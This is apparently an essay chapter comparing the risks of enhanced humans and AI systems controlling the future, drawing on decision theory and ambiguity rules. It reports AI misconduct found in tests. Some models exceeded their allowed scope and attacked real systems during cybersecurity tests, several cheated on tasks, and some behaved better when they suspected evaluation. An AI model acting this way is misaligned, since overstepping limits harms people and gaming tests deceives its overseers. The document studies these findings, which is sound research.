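Another approach is to infer a model's values from many of its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of wording.

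They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would predict the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

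This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, but they were also less willing to have their values changed, so a mistake in those values might be harder to correct.

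Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*, so a tenfold rate requires a difference of only 2.3*a*. If the model's choices depend little on the number of lives, *a* is small, and even a slight preference between countries produces an extreme rate. The result is still troubling, but it may reflect insensitivity to numbers as much as a strong preference for one nationality.

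Larger models also had more similar preferences, probably because they had learned from similar text. This similarity reduces the variance between systems, but not the ambiguity, since the shared preferences could be good or bad. Buying from a different developer would also offer little protection against a shared fault.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. They created seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 other statements, repeating each question 20 times. As an outcome improves, a model with coherent values should choose it at least as often. The table gives the share of the 3,000 pairings of an outcome with a statement in which the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models chose the outcome never reversed direction.

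| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Still, the results suggest that a consistent set of utilities for 500 fixed outcomes may not predict choices between slightly different ones. A system that governed the future would constantly face outcomes that no one had listed.

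These studies mostly record what models say they prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from consequential choices under uncertainty, and found that these inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than stated ones did. Forced-choice surveys are therefore weak evidence for narrowing the range of values new AI systems might have, whether their results look good or bad.

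### Conduct in tests and incidents

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards from 2026 do not show values improving steadily as models become more capable. In June, Anthropic rated the conduct of its Claude Mythos 5 as slightly worse than that of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but better than that of most other Claude models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did slightly worse on Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behavior.

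In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). It kept the rating at "low" in September (Anthropic, *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2 and explained that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are one model with different safeguards (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

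A "low" rating covers only the risk that present models will cause a catastrophe while people monitor them and their abilities remain limited. The decision maker needs to know more than this, because a system could pass that assessment and still have values that would be disastrous once nobody could overrule it.

In one of the incidents, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which gave it real opportunities to do harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about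 11% to 35% because of sampling error alone. That range applies only to this task with these permissions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the justifications it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This gap between answers and actions widens the range, because a model can recognize harm and act anyway.

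The strongest narrowing evidence comes from a much larger search, a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic ran after models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during other cybersecurity tests. An automated first stage passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan found the four known incidents and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by one partner, in which the models were told they had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

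Given the size of that search, frequent, obvious attacks in the company's tests and training are unlikely. The search is weaker evidence against rare or subtle misconduct, and an earlier, smaller search missed one of the four incidents. In many of the transcripts, the model also had no opportunity to do serious harm.

AISI has also looked for sabotage, a subtler kind of harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to engage with some of the work. This narrows the range of plausible values for models of that generation in that role.

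### How often models suspect a test

Good conduct is weaker evidence of a model's values if the model thinks somebody is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one alignment test before release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

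A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit to see whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. A judge found that it had done so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

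A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior considerably. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, so the fivefold difference may not hold for other tests.

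A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that its conduct was being measured, but Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated. Test results can therefore err in either direction. Apollo Research (2026) describes the worrying case, in which a model recognizes evaluations, behaves well during them and behaves differently in actual use. Until researchers know whether tests make a model look better or worse than it is, they should give good results less weight without assuming that the model is much worse than it appears.

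### What researchers can read inside a model

Reading a model's internal activity could make estimates of its values less dependent on how it behaves in tests. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical tools on this activity and could predict which outcomes a model would prefer, with better accuracy in larger models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that some actions were transgressive while it was taking them. The model also did not always mention in its written reasoning that it suspected a test, so the internal readings revealed suspicions that a reader of the text would have missed.

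Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, lets researchers recognize some concepts in a model's activity, but they cannot yet list everything it values. Kraus points out that modern chatbots remain opaque despite progress in this field, and that more sophisticated systems could be even harder to understand. For now, an alarming finding inside a model is good evidence of a problem, but finding nothing alarming only slightly narrows the range of values the model might have.

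### A human upload or an AI

People who know this evidence still disagree about whether a human upload or an AI would be more likely to steer the future well. Some think a random person, uploaded and carefully made smarter, would be far more likely to bring about a good future than a current AI such as Claude. Nobody can fully inspect or specify human values, but an upload would already have them, so a careful upgrade could preserve even the values nobody understands. People also have instincts for fairness and good reasons to share with others who might have been chosen instead. Those who take this view attribute much of history's cruelty to scarcity, which an upload with vast resources would not face.

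They regard a current AI as an alien mind that people can inspect or steer only to a limited extent. It might agree with people about today's questions but reach very different conclusions after centuries of reflection and self-modification. Some of them would still prefer a careful humanity acting together to any individual, because even the best person could make serious mistakes or become unstable.

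Their estimate depends heavily on the upload being enhanced carefully. If engineers increased an upload's intelligence with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever raises a score, they would shape its mind much as developers shape an AI. The upload might then keep little of the original person's values. A fair comparison would therefore match a careful upgrade with careful AI training, or a rushed upgrade with rushed training.

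Others expect AI values to be about as good as human ones, or better. They find the usual reasons for expecting AI to be worse, such as the claim that AIs will not be conscious, poorly supported. Companies at least train AI to be helpful, whereas evolution did not select people for kindness to strangers. Current chatbots also often seem more concerned about other people than most humans are. They also argue that uncertainty alone is no reason for pessimism, just as not seeing how a die landed is no reason to expect less than the average of 3.5.

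As the die example shows, ambiguity does not by itself lower the best estimate, but a die has known odds, and here the odds are in dispute. The estimate also depends on how AI comes to power. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 80% of AI systems have good values, and that a system with good values has a 5% chance of seizing power while one with bad values has a 50% chance. Among systems that seize power, the share with good values is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10), or about 29%. An estimate based on the average AI would therefore be far too optimistic about systems that seize power. This correction would not apply if people knowingly handed power to a system they had good reason to trust.

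Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to do badly even by standards that give humans no special status. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on their book's website, they respond to people who would welcome machines as humanity's successors. They mention Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome a future full of strange and flourishing minds, but they expect a superintelligence built by present methods to take the resources for itself and leave no room for others, and it might not be conscious.

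One argument is that most possible minds do not value diversity or the welfare of others. This matters less if training on human writing makes some kinds of mind much more likely than others. The characters that models adopt in emergent misalignment resemble characters in human stories, which suggests that today's models are far from random samples of possible minds. But researchers do not know whether this resemblance would persist in much more capable models.

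Kraus thinks confidence on either side is premature. He doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between training and evolution, because evolution had no engineer to pause it, test the results and make changes. He also thinks near-future AI might help align its successors. But he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and that it is far too early for skeptics to claim they were right.

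Much of the disagreement is about where human values come from. If they depend mainly on the structure of the human brain, an upload has a large advantage over an AI trained on text, which would copy only what people write about their values. If they depend mainly on culture, an AI trained on human writing starts with values much closer to people's than an alien's would be. Someone unsure which is true should include both possibilities in the set of priors.

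### Writing down the range for AI

Anthropic's *Risk Report* offers a useful structure for the estimate. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report, explains how the company separates misalignment it has already observed from two kinds it may have missed. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior in most situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the company considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone would stop it. Much of the reasoning relies on the claim that models probably cannot misbehave without leaving evidence.

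A decision maker can adapt this approach to a system that is powerful enough to shape the future and that nobody else may be able to stop.

1. Specify the system, the way developers trained it and how it would gain power.
2. Divide the possibilities into three cases. The intended values hold everywhere, they fail in some situations that training did not cover, or they fail throughout.
3. Estimate the chance of a good future in each case.
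4. Choose the most optimistic and the most pessimistic probabilities for the three cases that the evidence reasonably allows.
5. Multiply each probability by the chance of a good future in that case, and add up the results.

With the invented figures below, this procedure gives the illustrative range of 20% to 90% for new AI systems.

| Case | Chance of a good future | Optimistic probability | Pessimistic probability |
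|---|---|---|---|
| Intended values hold everywhere | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Intended values fail in some situations | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| Intended values fail throughout | 5% | 0% | 75% |
| Overall chance of a good future | | 90% | 20% |

The transcript search and the absence of confirmed sabotage are reasons not to treat the third case as certain, even in the pessimistic column. Emergent misalignment and the gap between what models say and do are reasons to keep the second and third cases likely in that column. Good test results can lower the pessimistic figures only so far, because the model may have behaved well only when it suspected a test. Evidence from current systems is also less informative about more capable ones, so the range should probably be wider for a superintelligence than for today's models.

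The upper and lower ends of the range depend on different assumptions. The optimistic column's zero chance that the values fail throughout looks overconfident, but moving five percentage points there from the second case lowers the upper end only to 88%. The assumed 95% chance that a system with the intended values produces a good future matters much more. If that chance were only 70%, perhaps because the developers had intended the wrong things, the upper end would fall to 67.5%. The lower end depends mainly on how likely the values are to fail throughout. Someone certain that they would fail throughout would put the chance of a good future at 5%, and would need a reason to accept 20% as the lower end.

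## Putting the outcomes on one scale

The ranges estimated so far are for the chance of a good future. They leave out how good or bad each future would be, which is much of the difference between the options. Enhanced humans with bad values might run a harsh but livable world, while an AI with bad values might leave nobody alive. To compare the options, a decision maker has to give each outcome a number, called a payoff, and combine the payoffs with the chances.

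### Zero, the ceiling and below zero

A convenient scale puts extinction at 0 and the best future that any mind could bring about at 100. These endpoints are conventions, because adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option has the higher expected value. The relative spacing between outcomes does matter. If a harsh human future scores 20, someone who maximizes expected value should be indifferent between that future for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction. A person who finds the gamble appalling either has scored the harsh future too low or does not want to maximize expected value.

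Some futures may be worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) models one in which ten billion people at a time live in constant pain for a billion years, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. He assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so this future is as far below zero as the best one is above it. On the scale used here, its payoff would be −100.

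Either kind of mind might produce such a future, since an oligarchy could consist of enhanced humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example, though not a prediction, of how an AI's caring can go wrong. An AI that cared slightly about people getting what they want might fulfill their wishes for spite and vengeance along with their better ones, and so fill the world with cruelty.

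### Whose good counts

Pettigrew's model counts only human pleasure and pain, though he notes that other people would include animals, or goods other than pleasure. The choice between enhanced humans and AI depends heavily on whether machines count. A civilization of machines with no humans in it scores 0 if only human good matters. If the good of every conscious being matters, it might score 90 when the machines are happy, or far below zero when they suffer. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the point with Neanderthals, arguing that their disappearance is little evidence that history took a much less valuable course.

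An outcome's score also depends on how value grows with resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think that confining humanity to a millionth of the universe would be a cosmic tragedy, even if the people there were happy. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might score that future close to the maximum, because a millionth of the universe is plenty for a few billion people.

Whatever standard the decision maker chooses has to apply to both options. Enhanced humans would probably approve of the world they made, and an AI might approve of the one it made, but the decision maker shouldn't use either's approval as the standard.

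### The illustrative figures

The figures below, all invented for illustration, serve for the remaining steps of the choice.

| | Enhanced humans | New AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if their values are good | 80 | 90 |
| Payoff if their values are bad | 20 | 0 |
| Chance that their values are good | 50% to 60% | 30% to 90% |
| Expected value | 50 to 56 | 27 to 81 |
| Expected value at the midpoint | 53 | 54 |

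The chances here differ from the earlier ranges of 45–55% and 20–90% because they are only chances that the values are good, while the earlier ones were chances that the whole future goes well. The payoffs account for everything else. Minds with good values can still make mistakes, so even then neither option scores 100. AI scores higher than enhanced humans if its values are good, because it could do more, and lower if its values are bad, because enhanced humans with bad values would probably still keep some people alive.

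If *p* is the chance that enhanced humans have good values and *q* is the chance that AI does, the expected value is 20 + 60*p* for enhanced humans and 90*q* for AI. At the midpoints, where *p* is 55% and *q* is 60%, enhanced humans score 53 and AI scores 54. That lead is too small to mean anything, since lowering *q* to 58% would put enhanced humans ahead.

The 0 for a bad AI matters more. If the payoff is −*x* instead, AI's expected value becomes 90*q* − *x*(1 − *q*).

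| Payoff if AI's values are bad | Lowest expected value | At the midpoint | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| −10 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| −50 | −8 | 34 | 76 |
| −100 | −43 | 14 | 71 |

Enhanced humans have the higher midpoint whenever the payoff is below −2.5. A decision maker can assign a payoff of −10 without thinking that a typical bad AI would be worse than extinction. For example, if extinction is worth 0, a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a future worth −100 average −10. The low end of the range falls fastest as the payoff drops, because bad values are most likely there.

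Human tyranny should be counted in the same way. If 5% of the bad human futures were worth −100 and the rest stayed at 20, the average bad payoff would fall to 14 and the midpoint for enhanced humans to 50.3. That is about the same as the midpoint for an AI whose bad payoff is −10. Much of enhancement's apparent advantage can therefore come from counting extremely bad outcomes only for AI.

### When spread matters

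At the midpoints, the standard deviation is about 44 for AI and 30 for enhanced humans. If the payoffs already measure everything the decision maker cares about, this difference is no reason to prefer enhancement, though many people would take it as one. On such a scale only the expected value matters, so an even chance of 90 or 10 is exactly as good as a certain 50.

Spread matters when the numbers measure something else, such as resources. Suppose one arrangement would certainly devote 50% of the resources within reach to good purposes, and another would devote either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. Both average 50%, but the second has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Economists call moving from the first to the second a mean-preserving spread. The table shows how four decision makers would value the two arrangements, where *s* is the percentage of resources put to good use.

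| Decision maker | Certain 50% | Even chance of 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value equals *s* | 50 | 50 |
| Value is concave: 10√*s* | 70.7 | 63.2 |
| Value is convex: *s*²/100 | 25 | 41 |
| Value equals *s*, but good outcomes get less weight than their probability | 50 | 30 |

Value is concave when each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before, as it would be for someone who mainly wants comfortable lives for a fixed number of people. For example, Bostrom gives individuals a concave utility over their own remaining life-years. The decision maker in the table with concave value would accept a guaranteed 40% over the gamble. Value is convex when each extra unit adds more than the one before, perhaps because a great civilization needs nearly everything to go right. In that case, the gamble is better.

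Anyone with a concave value function ranks a mean-preserving spread, which has the same average but more dispersed outcomes, below the original distribution. The HET Website, a reference on the history of economic thought, describes the general version of this ranking, second-order stochastic dominance. The ranking compares whole distributions because higher variance alone does not guarantee that every cautious person will rank a distribution lower.

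The payoffs of 80, 20, 90 and 0 are meant to already account for any diminishing returns. Taking their square roots because "we should be risk-averse" would count diminishing returns twice, which is a common mistake.

### Buchak's rule

The last row of the table uses a rule by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks a rational person may care about spread even when the payoffs are final values. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, calls the rule risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome, which the person will get at least, and adds each possible improvement in turn. With payoffs *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, from worst to best, the value of an option is

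*u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …,

where *P*₂ is the chance of getting at least *u*₂, *P*₃ the chance of getting at least *u*₃, and so on. The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. It runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1 and never decreases. If *r*(*P*) = *P*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *P*², which gives an improvement with an even chance only a quarter of full weight, and a risk-seeking person might use √*P*.

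Buchak's example is a choice between a dull job worth 4 and a start-up that yields 1 with a probability of 20%, 4 with 50%, 6 with 29% and 7 with 1%. The start-up's expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the dull job's. With *P*², the start-up's value is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or 3.10, which is less than the dull job's. With √*P*, the start-up is worth 4.88.

Defenders of expected value reply that a cautious person should give bad outcomes lower payoffs. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* explains why that cannot always work, using a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a standard version, people make two choices. The first is between an OK prize for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a good prize, an 89% chance of the OK prize and a 1% chance of a bad prize. The second is between a gamble with an 11% chance of the OK prize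 and one with a 10% chance of the good prize, and both give the bad prize otherwise.

Many people take the certain prize in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. If the bad prize is worth 0, expected value can explain the first preference only if 0.11 × OK is greater than 0.10 × good, and the second only if it is less, so no payoffs fit both. Buchak's rule with *P*² fits both if the good prize is worth 100 and the OK prize 50. The certain prize is then worth 50 and its alternative 49.5, while the 10% chance is worth 1 and its alternative 0.6. Someone who regards these preferences as a mistake, however common, will not be persuaded by this example and should stay with expected value.

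For the illustrative figures, the rule gives the following values at the midpoints.

| Attitude to risk | Enhanced humans | New AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, *P*² | 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Neutral, *P* | 53 | 54 |
| Risk-seeking, √*P* | 64.5 | 69.7 |

Any exponent above about 1.13 reverses the order, so very little caution is needed. The rule still uses a single probability for each option, here 55% and 60%, so it reflects an attitude to the spread of outcomes but doesn't account for ambiguity about the probabilities.

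When some outcomes are worse than extinction, this kind of caution can make extinction the preferred option. If a bad AI is worth −100, the AI option has an expected value of +14 at the midpoint, but *P*² lowers it to −31.6, so certain extinction would be preferable. Pettigrew reaches a similar result for humanity as a whole. In his model, a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, yet hastening extinction can still be the better choice under a sufficiently risk-averse rule. Many people would conclude that one of the assumptions must be wrong, but Pettigrew stays neutral on whether that follows.

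A government choosing for everyone also has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Pettigrew suggests it could use its own or some aggregate of the attitudes of the people affected, most of whom are cautious. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) examines the argument that people choosing for others should adopt those others' attitude to risk if they know it, and be cautious if they don't. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) that our actions affect which attitudes future people will have. This objection is especially strong here because choosing the next kind of mind also means choosing how much risk it will tolerate. They add that even justified caution might call for reducing future dangers directly rather than ending humanity.

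### Whether slightly wrong values lose everything

Assigning payoffs of 80 and 90 assumes that values can be good without being perfect. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that there is little room for error. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or love, but didn't care whether the discovery or love was real, would live in an illusion. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience could make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

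In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith writes that the closest thing he has found to a formal argument is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize for it hard enough. Slightly wrong values and the right ones give similar rankings of familiar options. But a superintelligence would search a vastly larger set of options, where the correlation might vanish. If it did, the option the superintelligence ranked highest would be no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter.

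Imperfect correlation alone would not produce this collapse. If scores on the two sets of values followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, options ten standard deviations above average on the wrong values would still average nine above on the right ones. Nearly everything is lost only if the correlation breaks down at the extremes, and Carlsmith acknowledges that when and why this would happen needs much more explanation.

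He also points out that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with perfect experiences inside a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard they too would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to remove suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both fight poverty today. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient producers of pleasure, the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would regard the other's future as a catastrophe.

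The usual reply is that people would agree if they reflected long enough, since they share a brain design and much of their upbringing. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But he does not accept the fragility argument's full conclusion, which is that each person should trust nobody else, and not even themselves after a book has slightly changed their mind. He expects a great many humans to create futures far better than a universe of paperclips, the stock example of a worthless future, and takes the argument as a reason to worry about any agent with unchecked power.

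Dividing power changes the spread of outcomes more than it changes their average. Suppose that ten enhanced people each controlled a tenth of the future, that their values turned out good or bad independently, and that the payoffs added up. The expected value would still be 53, but the standard deviation would fall from 30 to about 9. For ten AI systems trained so similarly that their values had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would fall only from 44 to 40. Division also doesn't help if every share is worthless. Carlsmith notes that in a world of many competing AIs, each could still be making a different kind of office supply.

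### The case for gradual loss

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that small errors in values would do so much harm. Grace argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, because people differ from one another and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went, so an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge.

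She also thinks Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. Leaving boredom out of a list of values is like a child leaving the nose out of a face drawn from memory, but systems that learn from thousands of photographs produce faces with noses. If AI learned values as well as it has learned faces, its mistakes would be small distortions rather than missing parts. In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, she says much depends on whether people can correct an AI faster than its influence grows.

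A commenter on that post raised a good objection to the comparison with faces. An AI that maximized its model of morality would look for flaws in the model to exploit, whereas a system that produces typical faces does not search for the most extreme one. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could produce an excellent outcome without perfect values, but they deny that mostly right values would give a mostly good future, because flourishing people are rarely the most efficient way to achieve any other goal.

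Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), largely grants the objection for AIs that pursue long-term goals as hard as they can, but not for AIs that only have to follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He thinks refusing a forbidden action is more like recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar picture than producing the most catlike image possible, and recognition takes less accuracy. If he is right, the loss from slightly wrong values depends on what people ask an AI to do. An AI that follows instructions also leaves people in charge, so the quality of the outcome would depend largely on those people's values.

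The illustrative figures change a lot depending on which view we use. For the fragile view, suppose half of the cases counted as good are slightly wrong and so worth 0, like all the bad cases. For the gradual view, suppose even bad values produce a future worth 40. These assumptions are also invented.

| View | Enhanced humans, midpoint | New AI systems, midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 53 | 54 |
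| Value is fragile for AI only | 53 | 27 |
| Value is fragile for both | 22 | 27 |
| Value degrades gradually for both | 62 | 70 |

Fragility is a strong argument for enhancement only if it doesn't apply to enhanced humans too. Anyone who uses this argument therefore has to explain why people would agree closely enough after reflection while an AI trained on their writing would not. The best available reason is that humans share the same kind of brain.

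## Rules that weigh the worst case

In the invented example, expected value ranges from 50 to 56 for enhanced humans and from 27 to 81 for new AI systems. The decision maker still needs a rule for comparing the two ranges.

One possibility is to choose an option only when it does better under every prior in the set. Enhanced humans would pass that test if every prior put AI's chance of having good values below 55.6%, and AI would pass if every prior put it above 62.2%. The illustrative range of 30% to 90% extends past both numbers, so neither option passes. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent discuss this approach in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* and note that it leaves many options unranked. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a preference "objectively rational" if every prior supports it and "subjectively rational" if it comes from ranking options by their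 lowest expected value over the same priors. Someone who has to choose needs a standard of the second kind, and there are several.

In the formulas below, *E*(*π*) is an option's expected value if the prior *π* is correct.

### Averaging over the priors

A follower of Savage gives each prior a weight *μ*(*π*), with the weights adding up to 1, and scores each option by its average:

Σ *μ*(*π*) *E*(*π*).

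The weights form a prior over priors. Suppose one expert puts AI's chance of good values at 30%, another puts it at 90%, and the decision maker trusts them equally. The average is 60%, which gives AI a score of 54. Enhanced humans score 53 by the same method, so the rule favors AI. It would favor enhancement if the optimistic expert had less than about 48% of the weight.

Savage's axioms support this rule. It adds only a set of weights, which affect the choice only through the average probability they produce. A 60% chance based on decades of evidence therefore counts the same as a 60% chance found by averaging the estimates of two experts who disagree completely.

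Savage himself was uneasy about this. Hansen and Sargent quote his 1957 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper, in which Savage wrote that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision if he knew of one, but added, "I despair of finding one."

### Maxmin expected value

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed such a model. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in 1989, have the decision maker score each option by its lowest expected value over a set of priors *C*:

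min *E*(*π*), over all *π* in *C*.

The rule ranks each option by its lowest expected value, which is 50 for enhanced humans and 27 for AI, so it favors enhancement. These values are higher than the worst outcomes, 20 and 0, because even the most pessimistic prior gives each option some chance of turning out well.

Gilboa and Schmeidler kept most of the usual axioms but weakened the one about mixtures. Under the usual version, a person who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure thing, which pays the same under every prior and so cannot make up for the weakness of either option.

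They then added an axiom called uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either one. Ellsberg's Urn I, which holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, shows why this is attractive. Tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so someone who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to prefer that to simply betting on one color.

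This kind of hedging works only when the options do badly under different priors. Sharing the future between enhanced humans and AI would protect it if the conditions that made one turn out badly tended not to affect the other, but not if weak institutions would make both turn out badly.

We can read the extra parameter, the set *C*, as the probabilities that the evidence leaves open, or as whatever set best describes how cautiously the person chooses. The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji object that the second reading mixes beliefs with attitudes. If one government uses a wider set than another, we can't tell whether it knows less or is more cautious. The first reading keeps beliefs separate, but then everyone who uses the rule has the same extreme attitude and considers only the worst case that the evidence allows.

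### Weighing the best case too

A less extreme rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the lowest expected value a weight *α* and the highest the rest:

*α* min *E*(*π*) + (1 − *α*) max *E*(*π*).

Enhanced humans score 56 − 6*α* and AI scores 81 − 54*α*. The scores are equal when *α* is 25/48, or about 0.52. With any more weight on the worst case, the rule favors enhancement. The rule is the same as maxmin when *α* is 1 and depends only on the best case when *α* is 0.

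The main idea behind the rule is that an option is preferable if its worst and best cases are both better. Here enhancement has the better worst case and AI has the better best case, so the choice depends entirely on *α*.

A hypothetical bet can help someone find their own *α*. Suppose an urn could contain any mixture of red and black balls, from all red to all black, and a bet on red pays 100. The bet's expected value could be anything from 0 to 100, so its value under the rule is 100(1 − *α*). If the lowest known chance of winning the same prize that someone would accept in exchange is 40%, their *α* is 0.6. The switching point of 0.52 corresponds to accepting a known chance of 48%, so very little aversion to ambiguity is enough to favor enhancement on these figures.

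The rule uses only the best and worst cases. If nearly all the evidence pointed to a 40% chance that AI has good values, but a 90% chance remained barely possible, the rule would give the 90% figure as much weight as if the evidence strongly supported it. The rule also allows *α* to be below one half, which amounts to a preference for ambiguity, so it does not always satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom about hedging.

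### The smooth rule

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use every prior in the set and keep beliefs apart from attitudes. The decision maker gives each prior a weight, as in ordinary averaging, but applies a function *φ* to each expected value before taking the average:

Σ *μ*(*π*) *φ*(*E*(*π*)).

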